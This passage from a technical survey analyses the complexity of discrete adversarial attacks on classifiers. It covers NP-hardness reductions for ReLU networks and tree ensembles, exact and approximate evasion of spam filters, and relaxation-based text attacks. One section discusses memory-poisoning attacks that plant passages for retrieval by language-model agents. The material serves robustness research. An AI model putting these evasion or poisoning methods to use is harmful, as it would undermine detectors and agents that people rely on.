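*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) contains a similar reduction from subset sum for "large-spread" ensembles, in which a small change to one feature cannot affect two trees at once. One case of the proof uses stumps, and another uses a tree whose depth equals the number s_i. A ten-digit s_i would need a tree with billions of levels. Writing down that tree takes too long for a valid reduction, so only the case with stumps is sound. The paper also gives knapsack-based verification algorithms that are fast when the numbers are small.

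### Logical formulas inside networks

Showing strong hardness requires a reduction without large numbers, such as one from satisfiability. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause of a formula true, and 3SAT is the version with three terms in each clause.

Let each variable be an input bit, with 1 for true. A term is then either a bit b or its opposite, 1 − b. A small piece of a ReLU network can evaluate a clause:

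C = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three terms).

If no term is true, the ReLU receives 1 and C = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less and C = 1. One more unit checks all q clauses together:

output = ReLU(C1 + … + Cq − (q − 1)).

This is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

Consider the formula "(u or v or w) and (not-u or not-v or w)". Its network is

C1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (u + v + w))

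C2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − ((1 − u) + (1 − v) + w))

output = ReLU(C1 + C2 − 1).

| u, v, w | C1 | C2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the original input is 0, 0, 0 and an attack succeeds at an output of 0.5. Flipping u makes the attack succeed, flipping v as well makes it fail, and then flipping w makes it succeed again.

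The same construction works for any formula. If setting every variable to false makes the formula true, then it is satisfiable. Otherwise, the network outputs 0 on the all-zero input, and an attacker who may flip any bits can succeed exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast exact attack would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

All the weights in this network are 1 or −1, and no constant exceeds q, so the problem is strongly NP-hard. The network also need not be large. A formula with 430 clauses gives a network with 431 units, fewer than the 640 in some of the networks that Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked.

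The same construction shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can guarantee a fixed positive fraction of the best score on every ReLU network. The highest score the attacker can reach is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the formula is satisfiable, so an attack with this guarantee would also decide satisfiability. A guarantee like this needs an assumption about the score, such as submodularity.

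In a small variation, the attack is hard only because the data is discrete. If we remove the last ReLU, let the score be C1 + … + Cq and set the threshold at q, the attack is still NP-hard, although the network now has a single layer of ReLU units. With fractional inputs it would be trivial, because setting every bit to 1/2 makes the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and the score reaches q, whatever the formula.

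### The same formula as trees

Kantchelian and colleagues use a reduction from 3SAT for tree ensembles. They build one tree per clause, and each tree tests its clause's variables one after another. The one path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf with value −q, where q is again the number of clauses. Every other leaf has value 1. The sign of the sum over all trees determines the label.

If all clauses are true, the sum is q. If any clause is false, the sum is at most (q − 1) − q = −1. In the two-clause example, the input 0, 0, 0 gives −2 + 1 = −1, and the input 1, 0, 0 gives 1 + 1 = 2.

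This proof sets no limit on the attacker's changes. Finding any input with a positive sum is already NP-hard, so the result holds for any measure of the size of a change. It also applies directly to binary data, because the trees only test whether a value is above 0.5. The trees have at most three levels of tests and the numbers are no larger than q, so this is also a strong NP-hardness result. Attacking a single tree is easy, so the difficulty comes from having many small trees that test the same features.

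### Attacks and certificates at finite precision

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove more general theorems about ReLU classifiers whose inputs have finite precision. They assume that some fixed number of bits is enough to write down any input, and that any two different inputs are at least a distance μ apart. Image formats and 32-bit numbers meet both conditions, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not. Discrete data of fixed length also meets them, since two different one-hot records differ by 1 in some entry.

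Their first theorem is that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any input within distance ε of the original gets a different label. This means that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. The theorem holds for the usual distance measures, for attacks that aim at one particular label, and for any classifier that runs in polynomial time.

Marro and Lombardi also reduce from 3SAT, but their original input is 1/2 in every entry. With ε = 1/2, the attacker can move each entry anywhere between 0 and 1. Values above 1/2 count as true and the rest as false. They design the network to output 0 at the original input, so the attacker has to find a satisfying assignment.

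Finite precision matters because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary. Marro and Lombardi use the function

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ,

which is 0 up to x = 0, climbs steadily and reaches 1 at x = μ. No allowed value falls on the slope, so the function acts as a sharp test. Since the starting point is not made of bits, their proof does not directly cover binary data, but the clause network above does.

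The opposite problem, certifying that no attack exists, is *coNP-complete*. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, any certification method, whether or not it uses search, must either fail to certify some robust inputs or produce some extremely long proofs.

### Training a robust classifier

Marro and Lombardi's main theorem concerns the search for parameters that make a network robust, meaning that every allowed input keeps its label. With 10 binary parameters and 20 input bits, trying every input takes about a million evaluations for one choice of parameters and about a billion for all choices.

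More importantly, a proposed attack is quick to check, but checking proposed parameters requires showing that no attack exists, which is itself coNP-complete.

Problems of this form belong to the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, the class of problems that would be in NP if one could get instant answers to NP questions. Most researchers believe that this class is strictly larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Marro and Lombardi show that finding robust parameters is complete for this class, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. Their reduction splits the variables of a formula into two groups, one of which becomes the parameters and the other the input. The parameters are robust when no input makes the formula true.

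The theorem contains a slip. Its condition is that parameters exist such that, if they are valid, the network is robust, so any invalid choice satisfies it. The intended condition, which the proof requires, is that parameters exist that are valid and make the network robust.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not require the network to be accurate. If all weights of an ordinary network can vary, setting them to zero gives the same output for every input, which makes the network perfectly robust but not useful. The reduction avoids this solution by fixing most of the network and restricting the remaining parameters to 0 or 1. It therefore proves that robust training is hard under such restrictions, but does not prove that it is hard for every standard architecture.

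The gap between attack and training may help explain why researchers keep breaking new defences, as Marro and Lombardi suggest, but they also list more ordinary reasons. An attacker can study a finished defence and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

They also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that reverses the asymmetry. It runs an exact attack on every input it receives and flags the input if it finds a different label within distance ε. If x′ is a successful attack on x within that distance, then x is also within ε of x′ and has a different label, so the exact attack on x′ succeeds and the defence flags x′. Running this defence is NP-hard, but fooling it with changes larger than ε is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

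The argument assumes that distance is the same in both directions, which is not always true of discrete data. A malware author who can add API calls but not remove them can turn x into x′ but not x′ back into x. For malware, Counter-Attack would have to search over removals instead of additions.

### Approximating the smallest attack

Instead of finding the best score, one could estimate the size of the smallest successful change. Let r0 be that size, and let r be a lower bound proved by a certification method, so that no change smaller than r succeeds. The ratio r0/r is 1 if the bound is exact and grows as the bound gets looser. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio of at most (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. Here n is the number of units, ln is the natural logarithm,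 and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. They measure the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes to all entries. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2, but a theorem about growing n does not give an exact figure for any one network.

Their reduction starts from *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a given collection. The clause network above carries the same limit over to discrete data. For example, a malware detector might raise an alarm unless the program contains at least one reassuring API call for each of n checks. One call may satisfy several checks. Each check is a clause with one term for each call that satisfies it, and the final unit requires all the clauses to be true. Each call corresponds to the set of checks it satisfies, so the fewest calls the attacker must add is the smallest number of sets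 that covers all the checks. So even when an attacker can only add features, no fast method can always estimate the minimum number of additions within a factor of about ln n.

The theorem also limits how tightly fast attacks and certificates can together bound the smallest change. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the bounds from a fast attack and a fast certificate were always within a smaller factor of each other, together they would provide the estimate that the theorem rules out.

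A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, is that solving 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Weng and colleagues show that, if this is true, no method can achieve the same ratio even when its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n^c, for some fixed c between 0 and 1. The hypothesis also implies that exact attacks on the clause networks take exponential time in the number of input bits.

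### A closest-vector argument for token attacks

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, studies language-model agents that store passages in a memory and retrieve them by their similarity to a query. An attacker wants to plant a passage that the agent will retrieve for a particular query, and may edit at most r tokens (words or pieces of words). An encoder turns the passage and the query into vectors, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between these vectors. It must be high enough for retrieval but low enough to escape a detector. Gowda claims that finding such a passage is NP-hard for piecewise-linear encoders, such as ReLU networks.

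The proof starts from the *closest vector problem*, which is known to be hard. Given some basis vectors and a target, the task is to find the whole-number combination of the basis vectors nearest to the target. Gowda translates this problem into one of finding an attack, so an efficient way to find the attack would also solve the closest vector problem efficiently.

The translation does not reproduce the full closest vector problem. Each token stands for one basis vector, which the encoder adds only if the token is present, so the coefficients can only be 0 or 1. The closest vector problem allows any integer. With basis vectors (2, 0) and (0, 3) and target (8, −6), its solution is four times the first vector minus twice the second, but tokens can only produce (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). A restricted version of a hard problem may be easier, so its hardness needs a separate proof. Here,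 the proof follows from subset sum, an NP-hard problem that is a special case of choosing 0/1 combinations of arbitrary vectors to match a target.

Another problem is that cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the passage with the highest similarity may not correspond to the vector closest to the target. For the target (10, 0), the vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 but is 9 units away, while (10, 1) has a cosine of about 0.995 and is 1 unit away. The proof also assumes that the sum has no negative entries, which the ReLU would set to zero, and it leaves out how to choose the edit budget or the detection threshold.

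Gowda's conclusion is nevertheless correct, and 3SAT gives a simpler proof. Let the encoder read n binary tokens and return the vector (f, 1 − f), where f is the output of the clause network on those bits. Let the query's vector be (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is then 0.8 if the bits satisfy the formula and 0.6 if they don't. With a retrieval threshold of 0.7, a detection threshold of 0.9 and r = n, the attacker can succeed exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

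The proof ends with the claim that the problem is NP-hard "under randomized reductions", which are translations that use random choices and may fail with some probability. The qualifier is unnecessary, because Peter van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that the closest vector problem is NP-hard under ordinary reductions. Randomized reductions were introduced for the *shortest* vector problem, for which Miklós Ajtai gave one in 1998. The 3SAT proof doesn't need randomness either.

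Gowda also attributes the hardness specifically to the discreteness of tokens, because the continuous version is quick to solve once the set of active ReLU units is fixed. But a network with 640 units could have up to 2^640 activation patterns, and trying them all would not take polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi's theorem covers inputs as fine-grained as 64-bit numbers, so attacks on deep networks can be hard even without a discrete vocabulary.

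### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All these proofs use a classifier built to encode a difficult problem. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely they are to arise in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy to attack, and their solver found optimal attacks on such ensembles. NP-hardness doesn't mean that the instances found in practice are hard. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but modern solvers handle many industrial formulas with very large numbers of variables.

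The limit on approximation also doesn't rule out good approximations on particular networks. On small networks where Weng and colleagues could compute the true minimum, their certified bounds were within a factor of two to three of it and more than 10,000 times faster to compute.

NP-hardness does not protect a classifier, because an attacker needs to succeed on only one input, and the theorems do not show that this input is a hard case. Protection would require *average-case* hardness, meaning that attacks are hard to find on typical inputs. Proving this takes assumptions about how the data arise. Marro and Lombardi cite work by Garg and colleagues in which every input must carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot forge. Other assumptions make exact attacks quick to find, for example that the classifier learned from data with independent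 features.

These reductions also build a new classifier, either a network or a set of trees, for each formula, so the theorems concern methods that must work on every classifier of a given type. They do not show that attacks on one particular trained model become hard as its input texts get longer. One can design a single classifier with this property by having it read a formula followed by an assignment and check whether the assignment satisfies the formula, while the attacker may change only the assignment. This construction does not show whether any trained text classifier behaves the same way.

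Most of the constructions also assume that the attacker can change every part of the text. If the attacker can make at most a fixed number of changes, m, trying every combination takes polynomial time, because the number of combinations grows roughly as the m-th power of the text's length. For the 100-word text, this search was manageable with two changes but not with five.

A much better general method is unlikely. If the possible edits are points in a graph, the score can count the linked pairs among the edits made, with each pair acting like the interaction term in the toy problem. An attacker making m edits can then reach a score of m(m − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains a *clique* of m points, meaning m points that are all linked to one another. With five edits, for example, all ten pairs must be linked. Every known method for finding cliques has a running time whose exponent grows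 with m, and most researchers believe that this is unavoidable. If they are right, an exact attack that scales well with the budget has to exploit some special structure in the score.

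## When can the best discrete attack be found quickly?

Suppose an attacker can make five edits, all at the same cost, and each adds a fixed amount to a score that starts at 0.10.

| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

With a budget of three, the best attack makes edits 2, 4 and 5 and reaches 0.58. The attacker doesn't need to compare all ten ways to choose three edits. Any other choice leaves out edit 2, 4 or 5 and includes one with a smaller gain, so swapping the two would raise the score. If a position has several substitutes, the attacker first picks the one with the largest gain and then sorts the positions by those gains.

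If a score rises whenever some underlying sum rises, the same edits maximise both, so the score itself need not be a sum. Naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter, has such a score. For each word in an email, the filter takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The sum of these logarithms, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is, gives the log odds that the email is spam.

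### Words with different prices

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, computed the smallest change that gets a spam email past a naive Bayes filter. The spammer must lower the email's log odds of being spam to the filter's threshold. If every added word counts equally toward the size of the change, the spammer can find the best words by sorting them by how much each lowers the log odds, but if longer words count more, this is a knapsack problem and therefore NP-hard.

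Dalvi and colleagues solve the second version by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. They first round the log odds to whole units. Let C(i, w) be the lowest cost of gaining at least w units using only the first i features. For a feature with a single possible edit,

C(i, w) = the smaller of C(i − 1, w) and price of edit i + C(i − 1, w − gain of edit i).

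The first option is to skip the edit, and the second is to make it. The cost is 0 when w is 0 or less, and infinite when w is positive and no features remain.

The three edits in the knapsack example cost 6, 5 and 5 euros and add 0.35, 0.25 and 0.25, or 7, 5 and 5 units of 0.05. To gain 10 units with only the first two edits, the attacker needs both, which costs 11 euros. With the third edit available, the attacker can instead pay 5 euros for it and gain the other 5 units from the first two edits as cheaply as possible, which costs another 5 euros. The cheapest attack therefore uses edits 2 and 3 and costs 10 euros. The running time is at most proportional to the gap in units times the total number of values the features can take.

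Rounding introduces a small error, but we can choose its direction. If we round every gain down and the gap up, any attack the method finds also works with the exact values. If we round the opposite way and the method finds no attack within the budget, then none exists. Smaller units bring the two answers closer together but make the table longer.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attacks on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Before any attack, the filter missed between 94 and 165 spam messages, depending on the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Adding up to 20 words got all 481 through, adding words totaling up to 200 characters got 477 through, and replacing up to 20 words with synonyms got 408 to 414 through. These searches are exact apart from rounding, so they measure robust accuracy instead of only bounding it. Robust accuracy on spam was zero against up to 20 added words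 and about 14 to 15 percent against synonyms. The attacks limited by number of words took less than 5 milliseconds per email, and the one limited by number of characters took around 500.

They also built a filter that accounts for the attack. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, it missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words. But the spammer had optimised those emails against the old filter, so this number doesn't measure the new filter's robustness. The new filter's score also depends on which original emails the spammer could have altered, so it is no longer a simple sum, and sorting may not find the best attack.

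### Attackers who don't know the weights

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider a spammer who can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The filter is linear: it adds up the weights of the words present and compares the total with a threshold. Every change to the spammer's ideal message counts equally. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-hard. A word with a tiny weight matters only if the other weights can add up almost exactly to the threshold, and checking whether they can is a subset sum problem.

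The spammer can still find an attack with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts from a legitimate message, which differs from the ideal message in many words. It then undoes changes one at a time, or replaces two changes with a single new one, as long as the filter still lets the message through. It stops when neither kind of step works.

To see why this guarantees a factor of two, suppose the best attack makes k changes and the search has stopped with more than 2k, none of them shared with the best attack. Let U be the total effect needed to pass the filter. The strongest change in the best attack contributes at least U/k. Removing any one change from the search's attack leaves a total below U, since otherwise the search would have removed it. At least 2k changes remain, so some pair of them contributes less than U/k. Replacing that pair with the strongest change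 from the best attack would still pass the filter and save one change, so the search could not have stopped. If the two attacks share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They knew the filters' weights, so they could find the minimum number of changes by sorting them. Across both filters and three word lists, the median attack used 10 to 17 percent more changes than necessary, and the worst used 50 percent more. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a word that affected the decision, which were 16.3 percent of runs on one filter and 27.6 percent on the other. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, which a mail provider might well notice.

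With known weights and equal costs, sorting finds the best attack on a linear classifier with binary features. The difficulty comes from unequal costs or from having to discover the weights. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, summarise the earlier work as showing that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with binary features, but that summary needs these conditions added.

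An attack can also need few queries but a lot of computation. Lowd and Meek count only queries. One of their examples is a filter that blocks any message containing every word of some forbidden group of k words. For a fixed k, the attacker can find the forbidden groups by testing every possible group, and then search for the best attack without sending more messages. But when k is 2, the attacker must find the smallest set of words whose removal breaks up every forbidden pair. This is the NP-hard *vertex cover* problem.

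### Replacing the score with an estimate

Lei and colleagues show that any attack becomes additive if we replace the score with its first-order expansion, which assumes that the gradient at the original text stays the same however much the embeddings change. The estimated gain from a substitute is the dot product of the gradient at that position and the change in the word's embedding. This gain doesn't depend on which other words are replaced, so the attacker can pick the best substitute at each position and sort the positions by gain. For 100 words with 10 substitutes each, this takes one gradient computation and 1,000 dot products, whatever the budget.

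Their proof mistakenly ranks positions by the value of the best substitute, without subtracting the value of the original word. A swap that raises the value from 0.9 to 1.0 would therefore rank above one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.6, although the second gains five times as much. The result holds if one ranks positions by the difference.

For a linear classifier, the expansion equals the score, so the attack is exact. For other classifiers, the attack maximizes the estimate but may not maximize the score. In the toy problem, the slopes at the original input are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, because the product b2 b3 has zero slope when neither edit is made. With a budget of two edits, the attack therefore chooses edit 1 and one of the others, and reaches a score of 0.40 when 0.70 is possible.

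### Limited interactions and small budgets

The toy score adds a gain for a pair of edits to an additive score. Finding the best attack on a score with pairwise gains can be hard, since maximum cut and clique are special cases. Marro and Lombardi list classifiers based on degree-2 polynomials, which can include such pairwise terms, among the tractable cases. They cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an attack. For bit flips, this algorithm can't be exact on all such classifiers unless P = NP, because it would then solve maximum cut.

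The best attack is easier to find if only a few edits interact. If q edits interact, the attacker can try all 2^q combinations of them and, for each, fill the remaining budget by sorting the other edits. In the toy problem, the attacker tries the four combinations of edits 2 and 3 and adds edit 1 if the budget allows.

Even when many edits interact, the best attack can be found quickly if each edit interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for every pair of adjacent words. Working from left to right, the attacker records the best total so far for each choice of the latest word and each number of changes made. Earlier words can't affect later pairs, so the attacker doesn't need to store anything else. For 100 words with 11 options each and up to five changes, this takes about 72,000 steps, while a full search would have to check about 7.5 trillion texts. Transformers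 don't have this structure, because attention lets distant words interact.

If the score has no useful structure, an attacker with a small budget can still try every allowed change. In the 100-word example, checking every two-word change took about eight minutes. Checking every three-word change would take 45 hours, and every four-word change about 15 months. An exact test of three-word changes is feasible for a few texts, but testing 1,000 texts would take a single machine about five years.

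### Trees that don't interfere

A single decision tree is easy to attack because the attacker only needs to find the smallest change that leads to each leaf. On categorical data, the size of that change is the number of fields whose current value doesn't lead to that leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves divides the versions of an input that the attacker may create into at most 1,000 groups, however many versions there are.

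Attacks on different trees in an ensemble can conflict. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which three trees test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17, and the attacker can change that feature by at most 2. If the feature starts at 11, lowering it fools the first tree and raising it fools the second, but no value fools both. The majority vote is therefore robust, although two of the trees are not.

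The second and third trees cannot conflict in this way. Their thresholds are 5 apart, more than twice the attacker's reach, so no starting value is within reach of both. In large-spread ensembles, this is true of every feature that different trees share. Attacks on different trees then change different features, and the attacker can combine them freely. To find the best attack, one computes the smallest change that flips each tree's vote, sorts the trees by the size of that change, and checks whether the attacker can flip enough votes to change the majority without exceeding the limit on the total change.

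This method requires every tree to have one equal vote. In boosted ensembles, trees contribute numbers of different sizes, so they can differ both in how many edits it takes to flip them and in how much flipping them changes the score. This makes the attack a knapsack problem again, so *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* uses dynamic programming. In the tree version of the toy problem, one edit to the first tree's features adds 0.25 to the score. For the second tree, one edit adds 0.05 and two add 0.60. The trees share no features, so the attacker only has to decide how to divide the edits between them. With a budget of two, using both edits on the second tree raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, while using one on each tree raises it to 0.40.

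To obtain a large-spread ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary one and prune it until the condition holds. On four public datasets, they could verify the pruned ensembles in seconds. These ensembles were also more robust than ordinary ones, with a loss of accuracy they consider acceptable. The required gap between thresholds grows with the attacker's reach, so thresholds 5 apart are far enough for a reach of 2 but not 3. The condition is also much stricter on binary data, where every test of a feature uses the same threshold, so no two trees may test the same feature.

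### Encodings that merge misspellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the model's input rather than changing the model. The attacker can make up to one typo in each word of a sentence. If each of 20 words has 50 possible misspellings, there are more than 10^34 versions of the sentence. Before a sentence reaches the model, a fixed encoding replaces each word with a token that stands for a group of words and their misspellings. If 18 of the 20 words each keep the same token however they are misspelled, and the other two can each get one of three tokens, the model can receive only nine different inputs. Running it on all nine shows exactly whether the sentence is robust, whatever the model's architecture.

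Some misspellings, such as "aut" for "at" or "aunt", can come from more than one word. If the two words have different tokens, the misspelling changes the token of at least one of them. One solution is to put any two words that share a misspelling into the same group. Every sentence made of vocabulary words then has only one encoding, so typing errors don't change the model's output. But this also groups "at" with "about", which share no misspelling, because other words link them.

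The method loses accuracy because the model can't distinguish words that share a token. Jones and colleagues therefore also build smaller groups that balance robustness against this loss. They represent each word by a one-hot vector and each group by the frequency-weighted average of its words' vectors. The penalty is the squared distance from each word to its group's average, also weighted by frequency. If two words make up 90 and 10 percent of a group's occurrences, the average is (0.9, 0.1) and the penalty is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. If they are equally common, the penalty is 0.5. The method therefore favors merging a rare word with a common one. If "abet" shares a token with "at", the model will mostly treat the token as "at", and the errors will occur in the few sentences that contain "abet".

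The encodings gave BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, an average robust accuracy of 71.3 percent on six language tasks. BERT with a spelling corrector scored 35.3 percent against a simple greedy attack. The first number is exact and the second is only an upper bound, so the true difference is at least 36 percentage points. The guarantee covers only attacks that make at most one error per word.

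### What each method removes

The fast exact methods work because the problem lacks at least one of three features: unrestricted interaction between edits, large numbers, or a large set of distinct cases to check. An attack on an ordinary transformer that changes five words in a 100-word text can have all three.

| Case | Exact method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score, equal costs | Sort the edits | Interaction |
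| Additive score, small whole-number costs or gains | Dynamic programming | Interaction and large numbers |
| Interaction only between neighbours | Dynamic programming along the text | Long-range interaction |
| Very small budget | Try every combination | A large perturbation set |
| Single decision tree | Check every leaf | A large number of outcomes |
| Large-spread trees with equal votes | Attack each tree separately, then sort | Interaction between trees |
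| Robust encodings | Run the model on every encoding | A large number of distinct model inputs |

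## Why do continuous relaxations give only approximate answers?

Most attacks on neural networks don't fit any of these special cases, so attackers usually use gradients. They replace the discrete problem with a continuous one, improve a solution step by step, and convert the result back into a valid input. *Linearisation* replaces the score with a linear estimate. *Mixing* keeps the score but gives the model weighted averages of words. *Randomisation* picks words at random and optimises the probability of picking each one.

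An example with one position and two possible words shows how these methods differ. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, −1 for the original word and +1 for its substitute, and a vector z scores 1 − z². Both words score 0, so no attack succeeds at any positive threshold.

### Replacing the score with a straight line

The first-order attack of Lei and colleagues estimates how much a swap will change the score by multiplying the slope at the original word by the distance to the substitute. At the original word, z = −1, the slope is 2 and the substitute is 2 units away, so the method predicts that the swap will raise the score from 0 to 4. The true score after the swap is 0, and no vector scores above 1.

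In the toy problem, linearisation erred in the other direction, estimating 0.40 instead of 0.70 at budget 2. The sign of the error depends on the shape of the score. If the score is concave in the word vectors, as 1 − z² is, it lies below its tangent, so the estimate can only be too high, and the reverse holds if the score is convex. The score of a deep network is usually neither concave nor convex.

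In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) measured the error of the linear estimate on FinBERT, a model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Their attacker can rewrite a sentence as long as its vector from a second model, Sentence-BERT, stays close to the original's. The budget is therefore a distance between two vectors rather than a number of words. They moved a continuous version of each of 190 sentences in the direction given by the estimate, and compared the predicted change in FinBERT's score with the actual change. The two agreed closely up to a distance of about 0.03, beyond which the actual change was smaller than predicted.

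Real paraphrases are much farther from the original sentences. There were generated paraphrases for 185 of the sentences, with a median of 35 per sentence, and the closest was about 0.25 from its original. So the linear estimate was accurate only for changes at most about an eighth as large as the smallest one an attacker could make with these paraphrases.

At large budgets, the linear estimate put the share of vulnerable sentences at about 97 percent, but trying every generated paraphrase changed FinBERT's label on about 39 percent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute the difference partly to the linear estimate and partly to the small number of paraphrases, since others might have succeeded. The 39 percent is therefore a lower bound on the share of vulnerable sentences, while the 97 percent is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is still useful for deciding which sentences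 to attack first, because it ranked sentences with a successful paraphrase within the median budget above those without one in about 91 percent of pairs.

### Mixing word vectors

Mixing gives each position a set of weights, one per word, that are at least 0 and add up to 1. The model then reads the vector

w(1) e(1) + w(2) e(2) + … + w(n) e(n),

where e(v) is the vector of word v and w(v) its weight. A real word is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The attacker can now follow the gradient of the true score with respect to the weights, instead of trusting the slope at the starting point all the way to the next word.

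In the two-word example, the best mixture gives each word a weight of one half. Its vector is 0 and its score is 1, while each real word scores 0. The integrality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. A better optimiser doesn't help, because it would only find this mixture faster, and the mixture isn't a real word. The network that counts satisfied clauses had the same problem on a larger scale, since setting every bit to one half satisfied every clause of any formula.

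The gap disappears when the score is convex in the word vectors. A convex function is never higher at a mixture than the weighted average of its values at the words, so some word is at least as good as the best mixture. But maximising a convex function can be NP-hard, as the reduction from maximum cut showed. With a concave score, gradient ascent reliably finds the best mixture, but that mixture may be far from any word. With a deep network, the best mixture can be both hard to find and far from any word.

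Rounding to the nearest word can also miss an attack that exists. Suppose the score is instead 0.6 at −1 and 0.2 at +1, with a single peak of 1 at z = 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5. The search finds the peak and rounds it to +1, where the score is below the threshold. The attack seems to have failed, although the word at −1 would have succeeded.

### Optimising the probabilities of random choices

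The *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack* (PCAA) uses randomisation. Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, give each position a probability for every allowed value and imagine drawing the positions independently. The attacker adjusts the probabilities to maximise the expected score, meaning the average over all the inputs that could result. (Their score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct label.)

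The average involves only real inputs. In the two-word example it is 0 whatever the probabilities, so the gap of 1 is gone.

This holds more generally. Fix the probabilities at every position except one, and let E(v) be the expected score when that position takes value v. The overall expected score is then

π(1) E(1) + π(2) E(2) + … + π(n) E(n),

where π(v) is the probability of value v. This is linear in the position's probabilities, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The attacker can therefore move all the probability to the value with the largest E(v) without lowering the expected score. After doing this at every position, the attacker has a single real input that scores at least as high as the original average. So if no budget links the positions, the best expected score equals the best score of a real input, and rounding costs nothing.

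The gap can return when edits share a budget. In the toy problem without edit 1, an attacker allowed one edit on average can make edits 2 and 3 independently, each with probability one half. The expected score is then 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.275, while the best real attack at budget 1 scores 0.15. The expected score is higher because the attacker makes both edits in a quarter of the draws, which exceeds the budget.

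Without a budget, finding the best probabilities for the clause networks is still NP-hard, because they would reveal the best real input, which is NP-hard to find. The difficulty now comes from rounding less than from *local optima*, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

The toy problem has no such trap at budget 2. The search starts with no edits and raises the probabilities in small steps along the gradient, keeping their sum at most 2. Edit 1's probability rises fastest and is about 0.93 when the budget runs out, while those of edits 2 and 3 are about 0.54 each. By then the slope is about 0.32 for edits 2 and 3 and 0.25 for edit 1, because edits 2 and 3 each become more valuable as the other becomes more likely. The search therefore shifts probability from edit 1 to the other two and ends at the best attack, which linearisation missed.

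A small change to the numbers traps the search in a local optimum. Suppose edits 2 and 3 each lower the score by 0.05 alone, and their interaction adds 0.70, so that together they still reach 0.70. When the search starts with no edits, the gradient is now positive for edit 1 and negative for the others. The search therefore makes edit 1 with certainty and stops at 0.35. This result is a real input, so rounding doesn't change it, and the whole shortfall comes from the local optimum.

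### What the working version changes

A random draw has no gradient, so Xu and colleagues imitate one with the *Gumbel-softmax* method. They add random noise to the logarithm of each probability, divide by a number called the temperature, and apply the softmax formula to get a set of weights. Nearly all the weight usually falls on one value at low temperatures, but at higher temperatures the model's input is again a mixture of values.

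In the two-word example with equal probabilities, the weight of the substitute at temperature 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is then 2/3, while the true expected score is 0. At temperature 0.1, the average falls to about 0.1. Lower temperatures therefore reduce the error but make the estimated gradients noisier. GBDA, a gradient attack on text published by Guo and colleagues in 2021, also samples in this way, according to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari.

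Xu and colleagues also replace the budget. Their original formulation limits the probability of making too many changes, but this limit has no useful gradient. The working version instead limits the sum of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability that a position keeps its original value. They use this sum to approximate the number of changes.

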